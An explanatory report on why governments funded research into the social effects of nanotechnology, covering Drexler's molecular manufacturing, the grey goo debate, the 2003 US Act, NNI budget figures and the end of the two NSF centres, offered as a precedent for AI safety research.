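# What Happened to Research on the Social Effects of Nanotechnology, and What It Suggests for AI Safety Research

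## What was nanotechnology expected to do, and what was research on its social effects?

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. From around 2000, the United States and other governments spent heavily on the field. They also paid ethicists, lawyers and social scientists to study its possible effects on society, although most of the technology did not yet exist. Much of the funding for this social research later ended, while the laboratory research continued. AI safety research can be compared with this earlier case because it is also funded partly on expectations about a future technology. It aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including advanced systems that nobody has built yet.

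Meanwhile, a separate and much smaller group, funded mostly by private money, was preparing for a more radical technology called molecular manufacturing. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed machines that would build products by placing molecules precisely. Both efforts used the word "nanotechnology", and people still confuse them.

### Two meanings of one word

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which has coordinated US federal agencies' research in the field since fiscal year 2001, defines nanotechnology by size, from 1 to 100 nanometres, because materials often behave differently at that scale. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), for example, some nanostructured materials are stronger than the same substance in bulk, others conduct heat or electricity better, and some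 change colour or react more readily as their size changes.

Many people were already doing such work under other names. The historian Cyrus Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, listed surface scientists, semiconductor physicists, molecular biologists, electrical engineers and half a dozen other groups, and noted that neither the scientists nor the policy specialists could agree on how to define what they had in common. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, called nanotechnology an umbrella term that grouped existing research in physics, chemistry and biochemistry under a new heading. Some of the scientists it covered found the term useful but equally confining.

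The word "nanotechnology" had reached the public with a different meaning. Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974, but Drexler made it popular. As a student at MIT in the late 1970s, Drexler had learned from the space-travel advocate Gerard O'Neill and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, and by 1981 was publishing on molecular machines. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) divided all technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms in large, uncontrolled groups. Molecular technology, which Drexler also called "nanotechnology", would handle atoms individually and with control.

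Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler in 1986 to prepare for this technology, later used two tests to distinguish molecular manufacturing from other small-scale technologies. The first is whether the method puts every atom in a designed place, and the second is whether it moves atoms in three dimensions under control. Chemistry passes both tests only locally, within a molecule. Microscopic mechanical devices have controlled movement but not atomic precision. Molecular manufacturing would need both on a large scale, so "it's just chemistry" was never quite an adequate reply. For the same reason, progress in ordinary nanomaterials gives little evidence of whether molecular manufacturing is possible.

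The two meanings of nanotechnology differed more in definition than in the hopes attached to them. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler looked forward to lighter spacecraft and devices that would enter living cells and repair them. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who would soon dispute Drexler's proposals in print, was similarly ambitious when he urged Congress to fund the field. By Peterson's account, Smalley testified that perhaps ten years of serious effort might make it possible to destroy cancers thoroughly, and that nanotechnology might also produce a cable strong enough to carry cargo from the Earth's surface to orbit. He expected the field to affect health and wealth at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and synthetic polymers combined. As *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (Selin 2007) observes, a definition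 by scale has little appeal, and it was the dreams that made the field attractive.

### Assemblers and grey goo

The central machine in Drexler's 1986 proposal is the assembler, a device of molecular size that builds things according to stored instructions. Roughly, a liquid carrying small molecules would flow past the machine, which would catch one and turn it to a known orientation. A tiny arm would carry the molecule to a chosen spot on the object under construction and press it into place, where it would bond. Then the arm would fetch the next one. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in solution until suitable ones collide, and the chemist controls only the conditions. In an assembler, the position of the arm would determine which molecules meet. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that the arm could also supply, by mechanical force, the energy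 needed for a reaction that does not happen easily. It also notes that Drexler never expected an assembler to build everything that could exist.

Drexler's best evidence came from biology. Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Ribosomes show that programmable construction is possible at this scale, but not whether rigid machinery could do it with materials other than the ones cells use. Heat is one obstacle, because it keeps molecules moving and knocks a flexible arm off its target. Designers responded by choosing the stiffest structures they could. By about 2000 they had computer models of a molecular gear, a pump and a positioning device, but nobody has built a working assembler.

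The proposal included self-replication because a single assembler would be too slow to make large objects. An assembler that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to make a one-kilogram object out of carbon, which would contain about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Useful output would require an enormous number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them is to have each one build another.

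The same arithmetic explains the alarm. If a replicating machine contains a billion carbon atoms and assembles a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, the copying time Drexler used as an illustration. If raw material and energy never run out and no machine breaks, one machine becomes about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings, and together they weigh only 1.4 milligrams. Some eight hours later they weigh a tonne and a half, and twenty hours after that they outweigh the Earth. Raw material would run out long before then, but the calculation shows how little warning a doubling process gives, because for most of its course there is almost nothing to see.

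"Grey goo" is the name for what would follow if such machines escaped and used the living world as raw material. Besides copying itself, a machine would have to carry its complete instructions and tools, find energy outdoors, and digest whatever it met instead of a prepared chemical feed. Freitas (2000) described *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* as the first attempt to quantify the danger, and proposed "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment, as a more accurate term. Peterson thought fairly obvious rules would reduce the risk of an accident. Under these rules, replicators would depend on unusual materials that only a laboratory can supply, and designers would encrypt the copying instructions so that a single accidental change disables the machine. Peterson worried more about deliberate misuse by governments or terrorists.

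Drexler had moved to a different design in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that replaced the swarm of free-standing assemblers with a factory. In Freitas and Merkle's summary, small organic molecules enter the factory, ten stages of progressively larger machines join them into progressively larger parts, and a product of roughly one kilogram and 20 centimetres comes out about an hour later. A fixed factory of this kind cannot escape and consume the natural environment. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made this point formally in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in June 2004, and the Foresight Institute announced the paper to the press in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). One news report, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), treated the paper as an admission that large-scale molecular manufacture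 did not need self-replicating machines. Drexler still held that physics permits runaway replicators, but argued that nobody would need to build them, which is somewhat reassuring about accidents but much less so about deliberate misuse.

Neither design existed, and their advocates knew this. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, says the reason to pay attention to the technology "before it exists" is to get a head start on understanding it and deciding what to do. Governments later accepted a version of this reasoning, but they applied it mostly to the other kind of nanotechnology and took their model from genetics.

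### Societal-implications research and the genome model

Societal-implications research studies the ethical, legal, economic and social effects of a technology. Sources also call it ELSI (for ethical, legal and social implications), ELSA (where the last word is "aspects") or, for nanotechnology, SEIN. It differs from environmental, health and safety research, which is mostly toxicology and exposure measurement. Toxicologists study whether inhaled carbon nanotubes damage the lungs, while societal-implications researchers ask who should decide how much risk factory workers may run, whether buyers have a right to a label, and who profits from the patents. Agencies count the two kinds of research separately, so any claim about how much governments spent on "the risks of nanotechnology" depends on which one the speaker means.

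The model for this research was the programme attached to the Human Genome Project, the international effort, begun in 1990, to map and sequence human DNA. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), the programme's architects had the history of eugenics to look back on, including forced sterilisation in America and the Holocaust in Europe, and they could foresee insurers and employers using genetic information against people. In October 1988 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced at a press conference that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. The first call for proposals followed in March 1989, with questions for applicants about what worried individuals and society, what could be learned from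 precedents, what policies were available, and how to involve the public.

The money came as a fixed share of the science budget. The NIH began with 3 per cent and reached 5 per cent in 1991, and Congress made 5 per cent its legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, its partner, set aside 3 per cent after Senator Al Gore told one of its officials in a 1989 hearing that the decision would signal whether anyone should take the department seriously. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) estimated that the whole project would cost about $3 billion over 15 years, so even the lower share implied some $90 million. This was remarkably secure funding for a programme that started "almost as an afterthought", according to one of its later directors, quoted by the National Human Genome Research Institute. Disputes over the programme's independence came later.

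The plan was for researchers to study the social questions at the same time as the science, and ideally have answers before doctors began using the results. Other countries and fields adopted this approach. According to Dolan and colleagues, Norway started a programme covering nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain science in 2002, and from about 2005 several European funders extended their genomics work to nanotechnology. In the United States, the NNI included money for "societal and ethical implications" from its launch. Schummer, in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology* (2004), took this as a sign that engineers and policy makers had learned from the genome debates and from consumers' rejection of genetically modified food.

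The genome project's approach to ethics research was hard to transfer to nanotechnology. The genome project had one product, a sequence, and a deadline for delivering it. Its ethicists could study insurance, employment, privacy and prenatal testing, where the institutions and some genetic tests already existed. Nanotechnology had no single product, so a scholar asked to study its implications first had to choose among sunscreen ingredients, computer chips, cancer treatments and assemblers. That choice largely determined what the scholar could say.

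### How promises raise money

Other scholars studied the promises themselves. Their field, the sociology of expectations, examines how promises and fears about a future technology attract money, people and rules in the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, described this as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. They studied forecasts about transplanting animal organs into people. They asked how the forecasts had changed over time, who was making them, and how people used old forecasts to construct new ones, rather than trying to predict whether the transplants would work.

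In a hypothetical case, a chemist tells a funding agency that nanoparticles will one day find and destroy tumours. The claim is vague but attractive, and the agency sets up a programme that calls for particles of a certain size that bind to a certain protein, with tests in mice by the third year. The grant gives the chemist a protected space to work in before there is anything to sell, but the chemist must now meet the milestones, and the official who approved the money must defend it. Borup and Konrad call this a promise–requirement cycle, and observe that the gap between promise and performance may narrow as the cycle repeats, but does not always. A 2006 article by Borup, van Lente and colleagues, quoted in Nerlich (2017), describes expectations as building "mutually binding obligations and agendas".

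Joly and Le Renard (2021) note that technological promises can take decades to come true. People who need to win support early are tempted to oversell. When results lag, people can stop believing the promise quite suddenly. Funders leave, researchers describe their work in other terms, and the promise may later return in a different form.

Hype is expectation that exceeds the evidence. It need not be dishonest, because a new field has to raise money before it has much evidence. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, found that early hype is commonly far out of proportion to the eventual outcome. Fears can also exceed the evidence. A grant to study the ethics of a technology that does not exist depends on expectations about that technology, as does a grant to build it. When those expectations weaken, the ethicist may well be worse off than the chemist, who still has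 a material to work on.

Research in nanotechnology has continued, although newspapers stopped getting excited about it years ago. The National Science and Technology Council reports a request of $1.45 billion for the NNI in fiscal year 2026, with 20 federal departments, agencies and commissions taking part. The request covers some work on chips and quantum devices that might have gone ahead under another name, but it is still a large sum.

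### Timeline, 1986 to 2026

- 1986: Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation* and co-founds the Foresight Institute.
- 1990: The Human Genome Project begins, with a programme on its ethical, legal and social implications.
- 1992: Drexler publishes *Nanosystems*.
- 2000: President Clinton announces the National Nanotechnology Initiative.
- 2003: Congress passes the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. Drexler and Smalley argue in print about molecular manufacturing.
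- 2004: Phoenix and Drexler publish "Safe Exponential Manufacturing".
- 2005: The US National Science Foundation begins funding the Centers for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University and UC Santa Barbara.
- 2013: The European Commission adopts responsible research and innovation as a theme running through its Horizon 2020 research programme.
- 2016: National Science Foundation funding for the two centres ends.
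- 2020: Horizon 2020 ends.
- 2026: The White House publishes the NNI's annual report for the 2026 budget.

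## Why did governments pay for this research?

Governments funded nanotechnology as a whole because they hoped for economic growth, and worry about a public backlash best explains why officials spent some of the money on research into its societal implications. In a common account, governments expected molecular manufacturing and hired ethicists and social scientists to prepare for it because the prospect of grey goo frightened people. The dates and the debates in Congress fit this account poorly. Fear of runaway machines did influence the US law of 2003, but by the time the two main research centres won their funding in 2005, the programme's leaders had distanced themselves from molecular manufacturing.

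### The promise of a new industrial revolution

The main promoter of the US programme was Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF). According to *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), Roco set out in the mid-1990s to separate nanotechnology from the exaggerated claims about it and make it a national priority. With the Cold War over, defence had become a weaker reason to fund basic science, but economic competition offered another. Japan's trade ministry had pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, and American politicians had seen foreign companies profit from American laboratory research. Roco presented a plan to two White House officials in March 1999. That November, a council of presidential advisers endorsed it, warning that the United States lacked the early lead in nanotechnology that it had once held in transistors.

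President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. He promised materials ten times as strong as steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and tests that could find tumours only a few cells across. He said some of these goals might take 20 years or more, and gave that as a reason for public funding.

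Governments' reasons for funding nanotechnology did not depend on anyone building a molecular assembler. *The Ennobling Unity of Science and Technology*, a history of materials research at the US Department of Energy, argues that the word "nanotechnology" mattered mainly in debates about the economic value of state-funded basic science. In the 1990s, the department's scientists treated it as one of several equally good labels for work they wanted politicians to support.

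Drexler still had some influence on the programme. McCray thinks that Drexler and other enthusiasts brought the subject to politicians' attention, notably when Drexler testified at a Senate hearing led by Al Gore in 1992. Six years later Neal Lane, then director of the NSF, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces to Drexler's writings. Officials used images from molecular manufacturing to promote the programme, although it included no plans to attempt molecular manufacturing.

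The economic promise of nanotechnology helps explain why some of the NNI's money went to philosophers and sociologists, though it better explains the program's size. Ralph Hall of Texas, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told the House in 2003 that the technology's "potential reach and impact" called for careful attention to its effects on society. Advocates who sought funding by promising that nanotechnology would change almost every product could hardly claim that it would have no social effects to study.

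### Bill Joy and the fear of runaway machines

In April 2000, about three months after Clinton's speech, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy took Drexler's predictions seriously but drew a much darker conclusion from them. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from earlier dangers because their products might copy themselves. A replicator could keep multiplying after an accident or an attack, whereas a nuclear bomb explodes only once. A small group might also need little more than knowledge to make a replicator, without the rare materials and large industrial effort that a bomb requires. Joy therefore wanted scientists to abandon some lines of research.

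The essay made grey goo famous, and its author was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he had co-founded a large computer company. Its effect on funding is much less clear. McCray found no direct evidence that it influenced Congress's debate on the NNI that summer. Members worried instead that agencies would duplicate one another's work and that the NSF could not manage such a fast increase in spending. Support from the semiconductor industry helped to win them over. The essay was also not the reason the programme had a social side, because the NNI had set aside money for it from the start.

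Joy's argument probably affected what people discussed. In September 2000 the NSF held a workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology, and Smalley's contribution to the published volume dealt with education and "the fear of nanobots". He thought such machines were impossible and did not want them to scare people away from the field.

The fear had grown by 2003. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) had described a swarm of tiny machines that escapes from a laboratory, and British newspapers had reported that Prince Charles was alarmed. In its report on the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation said that Crichton, the prince and Joy had all raised fears of a "gray goo" catastrophe. The prince wrote the following year that he had never used the expression and did not believe in the danger.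 The committee wanted a national centre to study nanotechnology's social effects, and wrote that this centre "directly addresses the ethical and health concerns" it had described.

That is the best evidence that fear of runaway machines helped to produce the research. But the same passage covered what the committee called "less sensational" concerns. NASA researchers had found in preliminary studies that inhaling large amounts of carbon nanotubes was dangerous, and a pathologist at the University of Liverpool had concluded that nanoscale materials were toxic and could easily enter the body. A senator could have supported the centre for these reasons alone, without worrying about self-replicating robots.

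### The Act of December 2003

The law gave the NNI a statutory basis. It began as separate House and Senate bills. The House approved the final text, a compromise between the two, on 20 November 2003 without a recorded vote, according to the Congressional Record, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The House had passed its own version in May by 405 votes to 19, a figure that people often attach to the final Act.

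In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), U.S. Congress required the programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns while the technology was still under development. It specified four ways of doing so:

- Agencies had to set up a research programme to identify the concerns and publicise the results.
- Every new interdisciplinary nanotechnology centre had to include some work on them.
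- Agencies had to combine social research with laboratory research "insofar as possible".
- The NNI's coordination office had to arrange regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels.

Congress also required an annual account of spending on this work, and asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to judge every three years whether the programme was doing enough to address the concerns. A separate section of the Act called for an "American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center". The center would conduct and collect studies of nanotechnology's social, ethical, environmental, educational, legal and workforce effects, anticipate problems and recommend ways to prevent them.

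The concerns that the Act named included the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, had pressed for such language in the House. In the May debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), Sherman predicted that genetic or computer engineering might create intelligences that would protect people, compete with them or regard them as pets. He did not expect this to happen within the decade, but thought that working out what to do about it would take longer than a decade.

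Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas also proposed reserving at least 5 per cent of the programme's funds for research on social and ethical implications, the same share that Congress had set for the genome project at the NIH. The House bill authorised about $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 per cent would have been roughly $118 million. Sherman told the committee that nanotechnology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology" (Semiconductor Digest, *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*, 2003). Members then argued about whether Congress should fix an amount at all, and voted the proposal down.

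Other attempts to commit money failed too. The Senate committee's draft set aside $5 million a year for the Preparedness Center, but the final Act did not specify an amount. *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), from AIP's FYI, reports that the House rejected Bell's amendment to require toxicology research. Three of the four amendments that members offered that day dealt with possible harm to society, so members were interested in the subject, but Congress was much more willing to order the research than to guarantee its budget.

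The most telling change was to a proposed study of "molecular manufacturing". Under the House bill, reproduced by the House Committee on Science in *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), experts were to examine the state of the technology, identify the main obstacles and try to agree on whether it was feasible. If it was, they were to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. The final Act instead called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices.

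In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves through their own attractions, as soap molecules do when they form a film, with no arm to put them in place. Chemists already knew that this worked in many cases, so the new wording avoided the question that divided Drexler from the critics. No one who spoke in the November debate mentioned the change. Congress still asked in the Act for a study of whether "self-replicating nanoscale machines" and their release into nature called for standards or guidelines, even though it had dropped the direct question of whether anybody could build the factories Drexler had in mind. The National Research Council considered his proposal anyway in its 2006 report.

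### Drexler against Smalley

On 1 December 2003, two days before the Act became law, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. The dispute had started with Smalley's September 2001 article in *Scientific American*, which made two objections to assemblers.

Smalley called the first problem "fat fingers". In a chemical reaction, the atoms that form a new bond also interact with nearby atoms. Smalley argued that a machine would need many tiny arms to hold all of these atoms at once and control the reaction completely. The arms, themselves made of atoms, would not all fit in a space about a nanometre across. The second problem, "sticky fingers", was that an arm that could grip an atom would tend to bond with it and might be unable to let go.

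Drexler replied that assemblers would have no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules rather than single atoms, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reactions. Enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without gripping every atom, so Smalley's argument would seem to rule out biology as well.

Smalley accepted the comparison but argued that it counted against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, and living things use them to make wood and bone but not steel or silicon chips. If Drexler's machines used something like enzymes, they too would need water and could make only a limited range of products. If they did not, Drexler had to say what kind of chemistry would replace enzymes. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would carry the molecules without a liquid, and cited the calculations in *Nanosystems*. Smalley did not believe that pushing two molecules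 together would usually produce the desired reaction, and accused Drexler of living in a "pretend world" and frightening children with stories of monsters.

The "fingers" objection was aimed at a machine Drexler had not proposed, and there was some experimental evidence against it. In 1999, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell University had used a microscope tip to move a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom on a cold silver surface and bond the two. Smalley's later question was better. Making one bond on a cold surface does not show that a factory could reliably make billions of different bonds, and Drexler had calculations but no working example. The letters could not settle whether mechanical positioning would control enough reactions to be useful, because that required experiments.

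In *Bounding an Emerging Technology*, Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin (2011) focused on how the exchange came to look like a decisive scientific contest, more than on who was right. They argue that "para-scientific media", their term for publications such as *Chemical & Engineering News* that stand between research journals and the general press, helped reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to a choice between two men. The stakes were whose work counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it, which in turn affected funding, legislation and public support.

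This interpretation fits McCray's account of the 1990s, when scientists worked hard to separate their laboratory research from Drexler's visions, partly because they feared that extravagant claims would damage the credibility they needed to raise money. But the letters cannot have caused Congress to drop the study of molecular manufacturing, since the House had passed the final text 11 days before they appeared. If Smalley influenced that decision, he did so through earlier writing or private advice. The published exchange confirmed that Drexler had already lost standing in Washington.

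### The example of genetically modified food

Members of Congress talked much more about public rejection than about grey goo. Their usual example was genetically modified food. Companies had begun selling it in Europe in the mid-1990s, although few consumers had asked for it and many could not tell which products contained it. Campaigners objected, supermarkets removed it from their own-brand products, and from late 1998 until 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Supporters of nanotechnology concluded that a government could pay for years of successful research and then find that people did not want the results.

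This worry was present from the beginning. In May 2000 Senator Christopher Bond, who chaired the panel that controlled the NSF's budget, spoke of the "hysteria and fear" surrounding modified food, and McCray notes that supporters of the NNI could easily imagine a similar reaction to nanotechnology. In 2003 Hall told the House that poor public opinion of a technology's safety could seriously damage its acceptance, as it had with nuclear power, modified food and stem cell therapies. Hall said scientists could not go on telling the public, "Trust us, it is safe." Hall also thought some of the concerns about nanotechnology belonged more to science fiction, but called the questions about the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment "very real".

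The House committee gave the same reason in its report. Citing recent debates about biotechnology, it argued that studying the possible effects early would increase public support for nanotechnology research and acceptance of its products. Witnesses at the committee's April hearing had also argued that the technology could flourish only if someone addressed the public's concerns, as InternetNews reported in *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns*.

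Congress wanted more than publicity. The committee also expected the results of social research to influence the direction of laboratory work, and asked for evidence each year that they had done so. Mike Honda, a co-author of the House bill, regretted that nobody had dealt early enough with genetic screening or privacy on the internet. These are reasons to study a technology's social effects even if the public is happy with it. But helping people make up their minds about a technology is a different job from persuading them to accept it, and the committee seems to have assumed that one programme could do both.

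Scholars outside government made a similar case. In *Mind the Gap* (2003), Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer of the University of Toronto complained that the study of nanotechnology's ethics was lagging behind the fast-moving science. They had found little serious published research on the subject, and warned that the gap could derail the technology itself. They had a current example in the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had earlier campaigned against genetically modified crops and was already calling for a moratorium on some nanomaterials. Their complaint served their own profession, since bioethicists would do much of the missing work, but it also gave officials who cared mainly about economic growth a reason to pay for research on ethics.

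The NNI's own planning focused more on public trust and the risks of nanoparticles than on replicators. From 3 to 5 December 2003, in the same week as the Drexler–Smalley exchange and the signing of the Act, scientists, social scientists and officials met near Washington to update the findings of the 2000 workshop. The NSET Subcommittee, which coordinates the NNI across agencies, published their conclusions in 2005. The participants disagreed about how well anyone could predict the technology or its effects, but they agreed almost unanimously that scientists should study the risks of exposure to nanoparticles. One of their main recommendations was that respected organisations explain the benefits and uncertainties to "solidify public trust" and help people take part in decisions.

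Britain had even more reason to remember the dispute over genetically modified food. In June 2003 its government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, and they published *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* in July 2004. The academies saw no evidence that self-replicating machines, the basis of the grey goo scenario, were likely in the foreseeable future, and treated them as a distraction from more immediate questions. They were more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, which they wanted industry to keep out of the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more about their effects. They also recommended early public dialogue and a research programme on the social and ethical issues.

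### The two centres and the common story

Officials made their largest commitment to social research in 2005, when the NSF chose Arizona State University and UC Santa Barbara as the homes of its Centers for Nanotechnology in Society. By then Roco had spent about a decade separating the government's programme from the more extravagant claims, Smalley had declared assemblers impossible, and Congress had removed molecular manufacturing from its feasibility study. This timing suggests that officials had reasons for funding the research other than an expectation that Drexler's machines would be built.

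A weaker version of the common story is still defensible. Officials who considered grey goo impossible could still worry that voters would believe in it and turn against sunscreens and cancer drugs. The Senate committee clearly had grey goo in mind when it proposed a national centre. Molecular manufacturing also supplied some of the imagery that made nanotechnology sound important enough to deserve such attention, whether or not the programme's leaders expected it to work.

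The evidence is limited because politicians give reasons in public that they hope will persuade others, and a member who voted for the Act may have cared only about a new laboratory in their home state. Trent Lott, for instance, supported the NNI in 2000 partly because it might bring research facilities to states such as Mississippi. The centres also did not depend on the Act alone. In a 2002 review, the National Academy of Sciences had already urged the NNI to find a new way of funding work on societal implications, and the House committee had the genome programme as a model.

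The American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center never opened. The two university centres took on much of the work that Congress had planned for it, but they lacked the fixed share of the budget that Sherman had wanted, so they depended on the NSF to keep funding them.

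## How much money was there, and when and why did it shrink?

The US government never spent much on research into nanotechnology's social effects. From fiscal year 2007 to 2013, the budget category that included this research received roughly $35 million to $42 million in every year but one. That was between 2 and 3 per cent of NNI spending, and much of the category's money paid for teaching. Officials dropped the category starting in fiscal year 2015, and NSF funding for the two main research centres ended in 2016. Overall NNI spending held up much better, and was higher in 2024 than in 2010, though lower after adjusting for inflation.

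The centres closed when their second five-year awards ran out, which is normal for research centres. It is harder to explain why no agency paid for replacements.

### What the agencies reported

The NNI has no budget of its own. As Sargent explains in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013), a report for Congress, each agency works out its nanotechnology spending with the White House budget office and Congress, and officials then add up the results. So the programme had no central fund to support ethicists.

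The 2003 Act required officials to sort this spending into budget categories, which US documents call "program component areas". The first plan, from 2004, had seven, one of which, "Societal Dimensions", covered both toxicology and social research. Agencies reported $73.5 million under it for 2006. A new plan in 2007 split it into "Environment, Health, and Safety" and "Education and Societal Dimensions", so the two can be tracked separately for eight years.

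The table shows both categories in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and as shares of the NNI total. The figures through 2012 are actual spending. The 2013 figures are a temporary level that applied before Congress passed that year's budget, and the 2014 figures are the president's request.

| Fiscal year | Education and Societal Dimensions | Share of NNI | Environment, Health, and Safety | Share of NNI | NNI total |
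|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 39.2 | 2.8% | 48.3 | 3.4% | 1,424.1 |
| 2008 | 37.7 | 2.4% | 67.9 | 4.4% | 1,554.4 |
| 2009 | 36.8 | 2.2% | 74.5 | 4.4% | 1,701.5 |
| 2010 | 66.9 | 3.5% | 90.2 | 4.7% | 1,912.8 |
| 2011 | 37.5 | 2.0% | 88.0 | 4.8% | 1,847.3 |
| 2012 | 41.9 | 2.3% | 109.9 | 5.9% | 1,857.3 |
| 2013 (temporary) | 35.5 | 2.2% | 120.2 | 7.3% | 1,649.8 |
| 2014 (request) | 35.7 | 2.1% | 121.1 | 7.1% | 1,702.0 |

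The figures for 2009 leave out $511.3 million that nanotechnology received from the economic stimulus Congress passed that year. That money included $9 million for education and societal dimensions and $12 million for environmental, health and safety research.

Funding for social research probably held fairly steady from 2009 to 2011, even though the category's total rose sharply in 2010 and then fell. The total grew by $30.1 million in 2010, and $21.5 million of the increase came from the NIH, which reported $4.5 million for 2009, $26.0 million for 2010 and $3.1 million for 2011. Another $5.4 million came from the Department of Defense, which reported nothing for 2009 or 2011. The NSF, which paid for most of the social research, reported $31.3 million, $34.5 million and $33.4 million over the same three years.

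In its supplement to the 2012 budget, the National Nanotechnology Initiative attributed much of the overall rise in NIH nanotechnology spending in 2010 to a few large awards. The NIH counted several years' money for these awards in the year it made them. The Initiative added that spending in small categories can vary widely from year to year as projects begin and end. The NIH did not name the awards in this category, so the explanation is likely but not certain.

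The episode also distorted the official running totals. In the 2012 supplement, officials put spending on education and societal research since 2005 at over $390 million, including that year's request. A year later, the National Nanotechnology Initiative put the total at over $350 million, even though it covered one more year. The NIH had first entered $26.0 million for each of 2011 and 2012 as well, and then replaced both figures with $3.1 million. The drop in the category's total in 2011 therefore mostly reflects the NIH's correction, and is weak evidence that social research began to decline that year.

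### How little of it was research

According to Sargent, "Education and Societal Dimensions" covered school materials, undergraduate programmes, technical training and public outreach, as well as research on nanotechnology's social, economic, ethical and legal implications. Agencies did not publish separate figures for the research.

David Berube, a communication scholar who studied the hype around nanotechnology, estimated that at most 1 per cent of the NNI's money went to societal research proper. One per cent of the 2007 total would be about $14 million, a little over a third of the money in the only budget category whose name mentioned society. On that estimate, most of the category's money went to teaching and outreach.

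The awards to the Centers for Nanotechnology in Society were smaller still. In 2005 the NSF gave $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to UC Santa Barbara, each for five years. It later renewed the awards for about $6.5 million and $6.1 million. The four awards total nearly $24 million, or about $2.4 million a year for the two centres together. That was roughly 6 per cent of the category and less than 0.2 per cent of the NNI.

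The centres' awards were only part of the field's funding, because the NSF made other grants for social research. But officials told the Congressional Research Service that the two centres met the 2003 Act's requirement for a national Preparedness Center, and no other NNI agency helped to fund them.

The NSF also dominated the rest of the category. It provided $36.8 million (88 per cent) of the $41.9 million reported for 2012. The NIH provided $3.1 million, and NASA and the Department of Agriculture's research institute provided $1 million each. Environmental, health and safety research, by contrast, had ten funders that year, none of which provided as much as a quarter of the money. No other agency had a programme on the social effects of nanotechnology large enough to take over if the NSF lost interest.

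### The category disappears

The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *2014 NNI Strategic Plan* (2014) announced that five budget categories would replace the existing eight from fiscal year 2015. The main reasons were that the programme had matured, put more emphasis on applications, and now included more agencies whose main business was not research. The new categories were also meant to remove overlaps that had made projects hard to classify.

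Under the new scheme, research on nanotechnology's social, economic, ethical and legal implications went into "Foundational Research", with the physics and chemistry of new materials. Education went into "Research Infrastructure and Instrumentation", with microscopes and clean rooms, and officials treated it as spending on "human infrastructure". Toxicology kept its own category.

This change ended the public record of spending on social research, though it did not itself cut any funding. After 2014, members of Congress could no longer tell from the annual budget tables whether that spending had gone up or down, even though the 2003 Act had called for an account of it. A programme manager could also let the work lapse without a visible fall in any published figure.

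Officials reorganised the NNI's working groups at about the same time. In 2013 there were four interagency groups, including one on public engagement and communication. By the 2014 plan, only two remained, one on environmental and health implications and one on manufacturing. A single coordinator had taken on some of the public engagement group's functions, along with education and societal questions.

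Social research later returned to a named category, which it shared with research on environmental, health and safety risks. By its budget request for 2023, the National Science Foundation was using five categories from a 2021 strategic plan. One of them, "Responsible Development", covers research on both these risks and the broader implications for society, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Program Component Area (PCA) Definitions*. Education, informal learning and public engagement belong to a separate category for workforce development.

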